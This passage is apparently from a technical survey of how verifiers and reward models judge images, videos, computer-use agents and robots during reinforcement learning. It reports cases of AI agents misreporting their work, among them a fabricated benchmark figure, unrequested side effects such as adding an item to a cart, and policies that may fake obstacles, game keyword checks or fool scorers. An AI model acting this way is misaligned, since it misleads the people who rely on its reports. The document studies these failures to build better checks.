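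Comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls per group, or 28 for eight images and 120 for sixteen. In a test on eight GPUs, this increased the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of sixteen.

The same experiments show that held-out scores can miss a decline in image quality. Training on HPSv2 made images oversaturated and less faithful to their prompts, but PickScore, ImageReward and a beauty predictor all rated them slightly higher than the original generator's images. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses a more direct test, in which a separate vision-language model answers four yes-or-no questions about visual styles that the prompt didn't request.

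### Sampling frames from a video

The simplest way to score a video is to select some of its frames, score each one as an image and average the results. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so the ten-second video of a hand setting down the cups would get the same score if it ran backwards and showed the hand taking them away. To check the order, the judge has to receive several frames together, along with the time of each one.

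The sampling rate determines how likely the verifier is to catch a brief fault. If a fault lasts $d$ seconds and the verifier takes a frame every $s$ seconds from a random starting point, its chance of sampling the fault is

$$P=\min\!\left(1,\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

If a cup vanishes for an eighth of a second, a verifier that samples one frame per second has a one in eight chance of including the fault. At four frames per second, the chance is one in two. To be sure of including it, the verifier needs eight frames per second, or 80 for the whole ten-second clip.

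Even when the sample includes a faulty frame, averaging can hide the fault. If one of ten sampled frames scores 0.10 and the others score 0.95, the average is still 0.87. Using the lowest frame score would expose the fault, but then a single mistake by the judge could reject a good video. If the judge wrongly finds a fault in 1% of good frames, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 10% of perfect videos when it checks ten frames and 55% when it checks 80.

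Fixed sampling times are especially risky in training. If the verifier always checks the start of each second, a fault that occurs between those moments never lowers the reward, so training does not discourage it. With a random starting point, the same fault sometimes lowers the reward.

People seem to agree about as well on whether a short video matches its description as on whether an image does. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and found 0.70 for videos and 0.72 for images. Those videos came from early generators. Whether the motion in a video is physically possible is a separate question, and the tests by Zhang and colleagues suggested that it is harder to judge, even for people.

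### Whose taste does a score represent?

Whether the bowl is to the right of the cups has a correct answer, but whether the scene looks better in muted or vivid colours depends on the viewer. A preference model still gives one score for everyone.

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer the muted picture and 40% firmly prefer the vivid one. A reward model that fits these choices scores the muted picture ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, because the logistic function turns a difference of 0.41 into a probability of 60%. The difference would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the muted picture 60% of the time, so the scores don't show whether people disagree firmly or barely have a preference.

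Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. If a group of otherwise identical pictures is half muted and half vivid, GRPO gives the muted ones +1 and the vivid ones −1, as it would if 99% of people preferred muted colours. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages the policy from making every picture muted, which would disappoint 40% of people. Win rates have the same effect if the judge always sides with the majority.

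Someone still has to choose the weights when separate scores are combined. The benchmark that Hong and colleagues used gives 70% of the weight to matching the prompt, 20% to realism and 10% to beauty. With those weights, training the 7B generator on HPS lowered its overall score from 0.4685 to 0.4514. With equal weights, the same ratings show a slight improvement, from 0.5113 to 0.5145.

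## How is an agent's run judged from screenshots or camera footage?

When an agent operates a computer, the screen shows only part of the result. A reservation, saved file or changed setting is stored in a database or on a disk, and a screenshot may not show it. A program with access to that storage can check the result without a screenshot.

### Scripts that read the computer's state

OSWorld-Verified is a benchmark of desktop tasks, such as changing a browser's language or adding a column to a spreadsheet. Each task has a hand-written script that inspects the machine after the run. The script for the browser task can read the language setting directly instead of interpreting a screenshot, so a half-hidden window can't cause a wrong verdict.

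These scripts still fail some runs that succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports a 2026 human audit of the benchmark. The auditors checked every run the scripts had passed and found no false successes. Two annotators then reviewed the failed runs of one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found 37 runs that had succeeded and the other found 35, with 34 in common. The scripts had passed 55.9% of the agent's 361 runs and failed about 159, so they were wrong about roughly one failure in five. The agent's true success rate was about 65%.

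The scripts read the state correctly but didn't allow for every acceptable state. One task was to add a column to a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. Another task was to name a photo after the mountain it showed. The script accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg" but not the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". In a third case, the agent switched the browser to Korean with a typed command instead of the menus, and the script failed the run.

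If a checking script rejects results that the user would accept, training on its scores teaches the policy the script author's preferences, such as putting the new column in C when another column would also do.

The absence of false successes is encouraging, but a policy in training might still exploit gaps that the audited runs didn't. A script that reads only the final state can also pass a run that succeeded by luck. Andrade and colleagues describe an agent that has to buy the cheapest product of some kind and buys the first search result without comparing prices. The script passes the run, presumably because that result happened to be the cheapest.

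Script errors also distort the measured quality of other verifiers. The best judge in *Agentic Reward Modeling* had an accuracy of 83.1% when measured against the scripts' verdicts and 92.9% against human verdicts.

Scripts also don't scale to arbitrary websites, because someone has to write one for every task and the scripts can't access a live site's database.

Having a model write the checking scripts saves labour but introduces more errors. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, had a model write one script per task, with full access to the machine. The generated scripts gave the same verdicts as the official ones on 82.4% of runs on Android phones, 75.9% on OSWorld desktops and 76.9% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. Some generated scripts checked the wrong place for the result.

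### Why judges approve failed runs

A judge that can't access the stored result has to work from the trajectory. Andrade and colleagues had 14 configurations of vision-language models judge about 1,300 runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites. The judges saw the screenshots and actions and labelled each run a success, a partial success or a failure, with partial successes counted as failures.

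All the judges approved too many runs, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Gemini 2.5 Lite accepted 96% of the successful runs but also 66% of the failed ones. In one case, a judge approved an answer that nothing in the trajectory supported.

The usual remedies did little to reduce the bias. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict raised the share of failures it caught from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and lowered it from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. A single verdict on a failed VisualWebArena run was right only 48% of the time on average, so more votes mostly repeated the error. Removing the middle label to force a choice between success and failure made the bias worse, and using a judge from a different developer than the agent's didn't remove it.

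The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two steps:

1. The model gets the task and the first screenshot, but not the run. It describes what a successful run would involve. For the restaurant booking, it might write that the agent should find an Italian restaurant near the station, set the party size, date and time, and reach a confirmation that shows all three.
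2. The model gets its own description together with the full trajectory and gives a verdict.

The order matters because a model that has already seen the run tends to describe success in a way that fits it. When the developers asked for the description and the verdict in a single step, performance got worse. These are some of the results for the two-step method, compared with a single verdict:

| Judge | Successes accepted, single verdict | Successes accepted, two steps | Failures rejected, single verdict | Failures rejected, two steps |
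|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 90% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 92% | 40% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 85% | 78% | 87% |

For GPT-4.1 Mini, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate ($J$) rises from 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36 to 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. GPT-5 started with the smallest bias and gained less, so the method may help newer models less. The judges also rejected a few more successes. Some were runs like the purchase of the first search result, which the script passed but the judge arguably had good reason to reject.

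The two-step judge also helped an agent more than an ordinary judge did in one experiment on VisualWebArena. Whenever the agent declared a task finished, the judge reviewed its work and sent it back with comments if it found a fault. The agent completed 45% of the tasks alone, 46% with the ordinary judge, and 54% with the two-step judge. The two-step judge wrongly objected to correct work on 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent still finished nearly all of these successfully.

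### How reliable were earlier judges?

AgentRewardBench (2025) was an early large test of such judges, with 1,302 expert-labelled runs on websites. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no judge in the original study had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge accepted were failures.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, and the benchmark also has weaknesses. In 707 of the runs the agent hit its step limit, and 94% of these were failures. A rule that rejects every run that hit the limit and accepts all the others would catch 70% of the failures without examining any screenshots, and 52% of the runs it accepted would be successes. Rosset and colleagues also had an expert recheck 30 runs that the benchmark labels as successes, and the expert considered eight of them failures.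 In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had opened one with a phone screenshot. The 8/30 figure is the share of labelled successes that are wrong. Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but that would be the share of failures that are labelled as successes.

Precision also depends on what a judge has to check. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to filter desktop runs for a training set, and people agreed with the model on 87 of 100 runs it had accepted. This is well above 70%, but the task was easier. The same model had written each task description after the run, as a summary of what the agent had done, so the description was likely to fit. Because the sample contained no rejected runs, it can't show how many good runs the filter threw away.

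### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research built the Universal Verifier to improve on two older judges. WebVoyager's judge (2024) gives a model all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many, along with the agent's final answer. WebJudge (2025) scores each screenshot for relevance and gives the model only the highest-scoring ones, together with the list of actions. It leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up.

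The Universal Verifier works through the restaurant booking like this (the points are invented):

1. **Write the rubric.** A model sees only the task and divides it into separate criteria, perhaps three points for a suitable restaurant, four for the right date, time and party size, and three for completing the booking.
2. **Match screenshots to criteria.** A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the best few for each criterion go forward. If the chosen time appears only in screenshot 12 of 47, it can still reach the judge.
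3. **Score without images.** A model scores the criteria from the agent's actions and messages alone.
4. **Score with images.** A model scores them again with the selected screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claims. A difference between the two scores suggests that the agent invented something.
5. **Look for side effects.** A separate pass searches for lasting changes that nobody requested, such as a paid membership.
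6. **Decide the outcome.** A final call decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The first step follows the same principle as self-grounded verification. When an early version wrote and scored the rubric in one call, it chose criteria based on what the agent had already achieved. Early rubrics also invented requirements. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on one website and songs by its performers on another. The old rubric also required a ticket price and two sets of links, so a good run got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the invented criteria, the same run got 5 of 6 and passed.

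Comparing scores with and without images is meant to catch small fabrications. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the page on its screen gave 2.8%, a discrepancy people could easily miss. Searching for side effects covers actions that no rubric can list in advance. One agent asked to compare two shops' delivery times for a coolant sensor also added the sensor to the shopping cart.

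The process score is the share of available points that the agent earns:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{max}_i}$$

Here $A$ contains only the criteria that apply. If the user adds "or at eight, if seven is full" and a table is free at seven, the criterion about eight o'clock is left out of both sums. Each criterion is also scored independently, so an agent loses points for a mistake only once. One agent had to find the net worth of the band member with the longest surname, and it picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth, which it did correctly, and the outcome still counted as a failure.

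The two scores mainly differ when something outside the agent's control gets in the way:

| What happens to the booking | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books the right table | high | success |
| The site demands a login that the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports this | high | failure |
| The agent books Saturday | reduced | failure |
| The agent books the right table and also buys a paid membership | reduced | failure |

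If a site requires a login in a random half of training attempts, an outcome reward gives those attempts a negative advantage even when every step was sensible. A process reward avoids this, but it could also reward a policy that gives up early and reports a plausible obstacle, so the verifier has to recognize which obstacles were real.

Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls, most of which can happen at the same time.

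### How well does it agree with people?

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifiers on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares verdicts on outcomes:

| Verifier and model | Kappa, 140 runs | False positives, 140 runs | Kappa, 106 runs | False positives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
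| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.36 | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.31 | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

The paper's abstract gives false positive rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, which are each judge's lower figure with its original model. The introduction describes a drop from over 30% to between 1% and 8%, the Universal Verifier's two figures, but "over 30%" is loose because WebJudge's lower figure is 22%. The rates are closer when all three verifiers use GPT-5.2. The two older judges then have rates of 7% to 10% on the first set and 26% to 28% on the second, compared with 1% and 8% for the Universal Verifier.

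The Universal Verifier accepted few failed runs, but it also rejected 32% of the successful runs on the first set and 31% on the second. Judges can err by being too strict as well as through agreement bias. On the first set, WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 accepted only 10% of the failures but rejected 44% of the successes.

Both kappas for the Universal Verifier are probably too high. Its developers used the 140 runs to improve it, so it may be overfitted to them. On the 106 runs, annotators gave verdicts before and after reading the verifier's reasoning, and the kappa of 0.58 uses the later verdicts. A separate comparison found a kappa of 0.39 before they read the reasoning and 0.63 after. Two annotators who hadn't seen the reasoning agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57, so the earlier verdicts don't support Rosset and colleagues' conclusion that their verifier agrees with people about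 as well as people agree with each other.

Some of the changed verdicts were real corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 because the agent set the right filters, but had missed a cheaper car visible in the results. However, 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure, in line with the verifier, and a detailed explanation can also persuade people to change a correct verdict.

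### What produced the gain?

Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the verifier's design and not to a stronger model. Their tests on the 140 runs allow a rough check, because they also ran the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o:

| | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | kappa 0.31, false positives 45% | kappa 0.43, false positives 10% |
| Universal Verifier | kappa 0.53, false positives 36% | kappa 0.68, false positives 0% |

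The Universal Verifier's results vary between runs, which is why the figure is 0.68 here and 0.64 above. Changing the design raises kappa more (by 0.22 or 0.25) than changing the model does (by 0.12 or 0.15). But the better model cuts the false positive rate by about 35 points, compared with about 10 for the better design, so the near-zero rate depends heavily on GPT-5.2.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that good rubrics accounted for about half of the design's gain in kappa. They call this estimate anecdotal because it comes from watching kappa rise during development. They don't estimate how much the handling of screenshots contributed, and they report no experiment that removes only the matching of screenshots to criteria. They attribute the lead over the older judges to the screenshot design in one place, and to the rubric, the two scoring passes and the outcome check in another.

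An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. On 594 tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to WebVoyager's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably in between. If the Universal Verifier accepts 68% of successes and 1% of failures, as on the 140 runs, the true rate $p$ satisfies 0.68$p$ + 0.01(1 − $p$) = 0.379, which gives 55%. With the error rates from the 106 runs, the estimate is 49%.

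### Inspecting the machine after the run

A judge that sees only screenshots can't check anything the agent never opened, however accurately it reads them. An interactive verifier addresses this by using the computer itself after the agent finishes.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* presents a verifier called VAGEN, which starts with the evidence that is easiest to get. It looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, which leaves out the agent's plans because they may be mistaken. If these don't show whether the agent succeeded, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't tell, it runs commands or clicks through the interface. For example, it can check whether the agent bought a certain book by opening the page of past orders, which is much easier than buying the book.

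The paper supports the idea that checking a task is easier than doing it by comparing the agent's success rate of 55.9% with VAGEN's accuracy of 83.1%. These numbers aren't comparable, since a judge that approved every run would also be right 55.9% of the time. Comparing VAGEN with other judges is more informative. VAGEN agreed with people's verdicts on about 92.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that saw only the recording and 87.3% for ProRe, an earlier interactive verifier. VAGEN's precision and recall imply that it accepted about 11% of the failed runs.

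VAGEN also worked better than ProRe as a training reward. Training the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN's rewards and to 30.5% with ProRe's. The benchmark's scripts measured these rates, so the final test did not rely on the verifier that supplied the reward.

A verifier that can click can also destroy evidence, for instance by saving a file that the agent had forgotten to save. VeriCUA, the verifier by Sun and colleagues, therefore allows only commands that read. It works in four stages:

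1. It explores the machine to find out which programs, folders and databases could hold the result.
2. It writes a rubric. Every mandatory requirement has to follow from the user's instruction, so that a folder it happened to find doesn't become a condition for success.
3. It chooses checks, such as a database query or a fresh screenshot, and uses each result to decide what to inspect next.
4. A fixed set of rules turns the findings into a verdict.

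VeriCUA treats the agent's own report as a claim that needs checking. It counts a requirement as met if one reading of permanent storage confirms it, and as unmet if two separate checks contradict it. It approves the run if all mandatory requirements are met, rejects it if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

In one test on an Android phone, the task was to record a single video. The agent recorded three clips and reported success. A judge given only the final screenshot approved the run, and so did a generated script. VeriCUA checked the phone's media storage, found the extra clips and rejected the run. The case shows that a final screenshot can miss evidence of failure. However, VeriCUA's instructions for writing rubrics state that "take one video" means exactly one, so the prompt may have contributed as much to the rejection as the storage check did.

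Verifiers can also reject a correct run. In one case, an agent queued tracks in the order the user wanted, but only the app's database showed that order. VeriCUA accepted the run, while the other two verifiers rejected it.

Sun and colleagues compared the three verifiers with the benchmarks' own scripts:

| Tasks | Final screenshot: accuracy, false positives | Generated script: accuracy, false positives | VeriCUA: accuracy, false positives |
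|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4%, 15.4% | 82.4%, 16.9% | 90.5%, 7.7% |
| OSWorld | 73.4%, 27.9% | 75.9%, 25.9% | 79.5%, 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6%, 24.8% | 76.9%, 21.7% | 86.4%, 5.4% |

The judge in the second column is a weak baseline because it is given only one image and answers in one word. VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of the runs, which the table counts as rejections. This keeps false positives down but rejects some successful runs. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 71.3% of the successes, compared with 78.1% for the generated script. Developers could leave the undecided runs out of training.

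Mistakes by the official scripts also affect the table. On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 28 runs that the script had marked as failed, and according to Sun and colleagues, the script was wrong about roughly 18 of them. Removing those runs would reduce VeriCUA's false positive rate from 13.9% to between 5% and 6%.

In a further experiment, VeriCUA could use only the phone's graphical interface. It reached a decision on 45% of the AndroidWorld runs and accepted 57.6% of the successful runs. When it could also use commands that read files and databases, it decided 82% and accepted 87.9%. It wrongly accepted three runs in each case.

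When VeriCUA has only a recording, it loses most of this advantage. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it was 87.2% accurate, compared with 87.0% for a single call to its underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. Exploration helped more on the 284 hardest runs, where VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call to Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.0%, but Claude Opus 4.8 almost matched VeriCUA with 69.7%. VeriCUA also used about ten times as many tokens on these recordings as three simpler judges combined.

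An interactive verifier has access to the agent's machine but not to the restaurant's server. To check the booking, it could open the user's list of reservations or look for a confirmation e-mail. If the site offers neither, it has to rely on the screenshots.

### Judging a robot from video

In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object, just as a script reads a computer's settings. A real robot's workspace has no such record, so the verifier usually depends on cameras, and a camera's angle can hide a failure.

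Suppose a robot has to hang a wrench on a hook, but the wrench ends up 1 cm in front of the hook, still in the gripper. In the image from a camera facing the hook from a metre away, the wrench appears in the right place and only about 1% larger than it should, or two pixels on a width of 200. From a second camera at an angle $\theta$ to the first, a gap of $d$ centimetres appears as a sideways shift of about $d \sin\theta$. The shift is the full centimetre at 90 degrees but only 0.17 cm at 10 degrees. A second camera therefore helps only if it faces the hook from a clearly different direction and the gripper doesn't block its view.

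Timing matters as well. If the video ends before the gripper lets go, it can't show whether the wrench would stay on the hook.

Andrade and colleagues tested a judge on a simulated version of this task from the robomimic benchmark. The robot inserts an L-shaped piece into a base and then hangs a wrench on it. Every 20 time steps, the judge checked progress using a description of the task, the first image and the latest image. If it judged the robot to be off track, the robot's control policy replanned its next movements.

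| | At least the first part done | Both parts done |
|---|---|---|
| Control policy alone | 68% | 24% |
| With an ordinary judge | 78% | 16% |
| With self-grounded verification | 72% | 32% |

With the ordinary judge, the robot completed the first part more often but the whole task less often. Andrade and colleagues attribute this to agreement bias, since a judge that approves the work too early doesn't trigger a new plan. The results fit that explanation, but each row covers only 50 attempts. The rates of 24%, 16% and 32% are 12, 8 and 16 successes, and differences of four successes could easily be chance.

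## Do tools, checklists and marked evidence make a judge more reliable?

A judge that looks at an image only once depends entirely on that one reading. Developers have tried to reduce this dependence by giving the judge tools, such as an object detector or a zoom function. They have also split the verdict into a checklist that programs and text-only models can score, or asked for a written description of the image that another model can check. All of these methods have improved results in published tests, but often by only a few points after subtracting the effect of the training that came with them. A model still has to read the image, and few of the papers measure how often it misreads it.

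### Checking where the policy points

Suppose the policy has to say whether the left cup is upside down, and its reasoning gives the coordinates of the cup that it means. A verifier can then check that there is a cup at that point. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, present a verifier called Argos that does this during training:

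1. A program splits the response into its reasoning, its final answer, and any points or time segments that it mentions.
2. A multimodal model chooses the scoring functions. Its instructions call for one function that checks the points and one that checks the answer, either by exact match, within a 5% tolerance or by meaning. It can add a function that scores the reasoning.
3. The chosen functions return their scores.
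4. A formula combines the scores into one reward.

The choice of functions depends mainly on whether the image is a photograph or a drawing and on the form of the answer, so a fixed table could probably cover most cases.

To check a point, Argos passes the policy's name for the object ("cup") to a detector, which draws a box around the object. A second model traces the object's outline inside the box, and the point scores 1 if it lies within the outline. Detectors may work badly on charts and other drawn images, so for these Argos instead uses a model trained to point at things. To check a claim about a time segment, such as "from second 4 to second 6, the hand sets down the second cup", Argos gives the frames from that segment to a vision-language model, which returns 1 if they match the description and 0 otherwise.

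Yao and colleagues found that keyword checks for visual evidence were associated with more reward hacking, and a location is harder to fake than a keyword. But the point check mostly tests whether the policy locates an object correctly, and much less whether it describes the object correctly. A policy that points at the third bar of the sales chart and misreads its height as 49 still gets full credit for the point. The policy also chooses which objects to name, and the score is an average over the points it gives, so it could score well by pointing only at large, obvious objects.

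The combined reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } a<\tau\\[4pt] \dfrac{w_1 a+w_2\,p+w_3\,q}{w_1+w_2+w_3} & \text{if } a\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the score for the answer, $p$ the share of correct points, and $q$ the probability that a larger model gives to the policy's answer after reading its reasoning. The threshold $\tau$ is 1, and the weights are 1 for the answer, 1 for the points and 0.1 for the reasoning. A wrong answer therefore gets 0, however good its points are. A right answer with half its points correct and a reasoning score of 0.8 gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.08)/2.1 = 0.75, and a right answer with nothing else in its favour gets 0.48.

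This gate prevents a detector's mistake from ranking a wrong answer above a right one, but it doesn't help when all eight attempts in a group are right. Their answer scores are then equal, and GRPO scales up whatever differences remain in the rewards. If the detector wrongly rejects a point in one attempt and the other seven have equal rewards, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65.

Tan and colleagues measured what each part of the reward adds by training three versions of the same model on about 1,500 samples. The table shows five of the eight benchmarks, which cover spatial questions (BLINK and CV-Bench), visual hallucination (CounterCurate and HallusionBench) and simulated household tasks (EB-Alfred), together with the mean of all eight:

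| Reward | BLINK | CV-Bench | CounterCurate | HallusionBench | EB-Alfred | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 52.3 |
| Answer and points | 56.9 | 76.9 | 81.9 | 48.7 | 14.0 | 52.5 |
| Answer, points and reasoning | 57.6 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 49.1 | 14.3 | 53.3 |

The full reward beats the answer-only reward by about one point on average and by no more than two points on any benchmark. Most of that gain came with the reasoning score, although its weight is only 0.1, and the point check added 0.2 points. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. On EB-Alfred, for example, 1.2 points is about four tasks out of 300.

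The main gains are larger, but they include the effect of other training. On CounterCurate, the base model scored 61.4 and the final model 85.3, but the answer-only version in the small experiment already reached 82.5. Argos may have contributed to that score too, because Tan and colleagues also used it to filter the examples that the model first learned from. Only about 3% of the generated reasoning traces were usable, so they had to generate many traces for each one they kept.

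There is also a theoretical argument for combining several imperfect rewards. If one answer is better than another on all $m$ rewards, the chance that the combined score ranks them wrongly is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\; m\,\frac{w_{\min}^2}{w_{\max}^2}\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the better answer's lead on each reward, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest weights. With equal weights, each further reward makes a wrong ranking less likely. But the proof assumes that the noise has the same average for every answer. A detector that always mistakes a certain kind of shadow for a cup breaks this assumption, and such systematic errors are the ones that a policy can learn to exploit.

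The bound also gives little support to the weights that Tan and colleagues chose. The factor $m\,w_{\min}^2/w_{\max}^2$ is 1 for a single reward but 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 for three rewards with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, so the guarantee is much weaker with all three. The theorem therefore can't explain why the additional rewards would help, though it doesn't show that they do harm.

### A judge that zooms in and searches

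A judge can also use tools itself. In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to compare answers this way. The model reasons, calls a tool and examines the result, and repeats these steps until it can give a verdict. It can crop and enlarge part of an image, fetch pages from a long document, or run one of 19 text checks, such as a word count.

In one example, two answers give different zip codes for the address on a consumer complaint form. The untrained model picks the answer with 89104, with the explanation that this number is clearly visible in the document. ARM-Thinker searches the document for the address, retrieves five pages, finds 89706 on one of them and correctly picks the answer with that zip code.

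Enlarging a region can help when the vision encoder has lost a small detail, because the encoder processes that region again with more pixels. But the judge still has to choose the right region, and a bad crop or search can leave out the evidence.

ARM-Thinker first learned from recorded runs of stronger models, then trained with GRPO in two stages. The first stage rewarded trying tools. The second mainly rewarded correct verdicts, with a bonus when the verdict was correct and a tool call succeeded. Ding and colleagues describe the bonus as credit for tool use that contributes to the verdict, but the formula doesn't depend on whether the tool's result affected the verdict.

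The design of the bonus had a modest effect. With no reward for using tools, the judge made about 0.7 calls per task and reached 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for any run that used a tool raised the average to 1.15 calls and accuracy to 78.5%. The conditional bonus gave the highest accuracy of the three, with about 1.12 calls.

Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,499 judgments called ARMBench-VL, on which tools should be useful. The table shows accuracy on it and on V*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs:

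| Model | ARMBench-VL, no tools | ARMBench-VL, tools | V*, no tools | V*, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1 | 44.3 | 75.4 | 50.3 |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2 | 64.6 | 82.2 | 86.4 |

Before training, the model behind ARM-Thinker did worse with tools, losing a third of its accuracy on V*. So simply adding tools to an existing judge is not enough. After training, ARM-Thinker scored 18.5 points higher than the original model on ARMBench-VL. Without tools, it still scored 13.1 points higher, so the tools accounted for 5.4 points of the gain.

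ARM-Thinker's gains don't all reflect better perception. Its accuracy rose most on instruction following, by 28.4 points, but the tools for that task only check text, such as whether a story has between 120 and 150 words. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points on fine visual details and 11.3 on long documents. On documents, ARM-Thinker reached 52.4%, still below GPT-4o's 58.7%. On VL-RewardBench, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, 67.8% to 65.8%.

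### Checklists that hide the image

A judge may do better without the image, which is why the judge for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* doesn't see it by default. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in its RLR3 method. Several frontier models propose criteria from the image and the question, and another step merges their lists and keeps the criteria most of the models agree on. As with the Universal Verifier for web agents, the rubric is written before any attempt is scored.

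For the sales chart, the criteria might be that the answer is 14, that the third bar stands at 52, and that the response makes clear what the numbers measure. RLR3 scores each criterion in one of two ways:

- If the criterion has an exact value, a text-only model extracts the policy's value from the response and a program compares it with the reference. The extractor doesn't get the reference.
- If the criterion needs an understanding of language, a text-only judge compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

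Neither model gets the image. If the extractor could see the chart, it might work out the answer itself and report 14 even though the response never gave a number. The policy would then earn a reward for the extractor's work. Hiding the reference from the extractor similarly prevents it from copying the right answer instead of looking for the policy's.

One test question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the reference answer is "boiler". A long response describes the process and mentions "the main heat exchange vessel" but never says "boiler". The extractor finds no answer, so the program scores it 0. A judge that is given the reference answer gives full credit because the description fits a boiler.

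Yu and colleagues tested the scoring model on 1,000 responses that a language model had written to be bad in a particular way, with 250 of each kind. The table shows the false positive rate, here the share of criteria that wrongly received credit:

| Kind of response | RLR3 | Scorer sees the image | Extractor sees the reference | No fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
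| Off topic | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the scorer | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

Hiding the image helps most when the response has no final answer. This fits the explanation that a scorer that can see the image fills in the missing answer itself. The other differences in that column are at most one point and could be chance. Hiding the reference has a larger effect. On ordinary responses, all four versions were about 95% accurate, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed these differences.

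The scorer is still easy to fool in some ways. Even the full method gave undeserved credit on 18% of the criteria when responses were deliberately deceptive. On those responses, the false positive rate was 21.4% for the extractor route and 13.7% for the text judge, although the two routes handle different criteria.

To test whether this helps in training, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three datasets, once with an ordinary answer check and once with RLR3. The untrained model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. Using RLR3 instead of the answer check raised the trained model's average from 76.4 to 77.7 with the first dataset, from 76.4 to 78.1 with the second and from 77.4 to 78.2 with the third. The consistent gains are encouraging, but Yu and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks, so all the trained scores are somewhat too high.

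RLR3 also has strict rules for combining criteria. An attempt gets 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This prevents an attempt from making up for a wrong answer with extra details, but it can also leave a nearly perfect attempt with no reward. Suppose two essential criteria each check a transcription, and the attempts in a group score between 0.98 and 1 on both. To make small differences count, RLR3 stretches these scores so that 0.98 becomes 0.5 and 1 stays at 1. An attempt with 0.99 on both then has 0.75 on both, which counts as only partly meeting two essential criteria, so it gets 0.

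Without the image, the scorer can't check whether the rubric is correct. If most of the frontier models misread the third bar as 53, the scorer will reject every attempt that correctly reads 52.

### Describing the image before judging it

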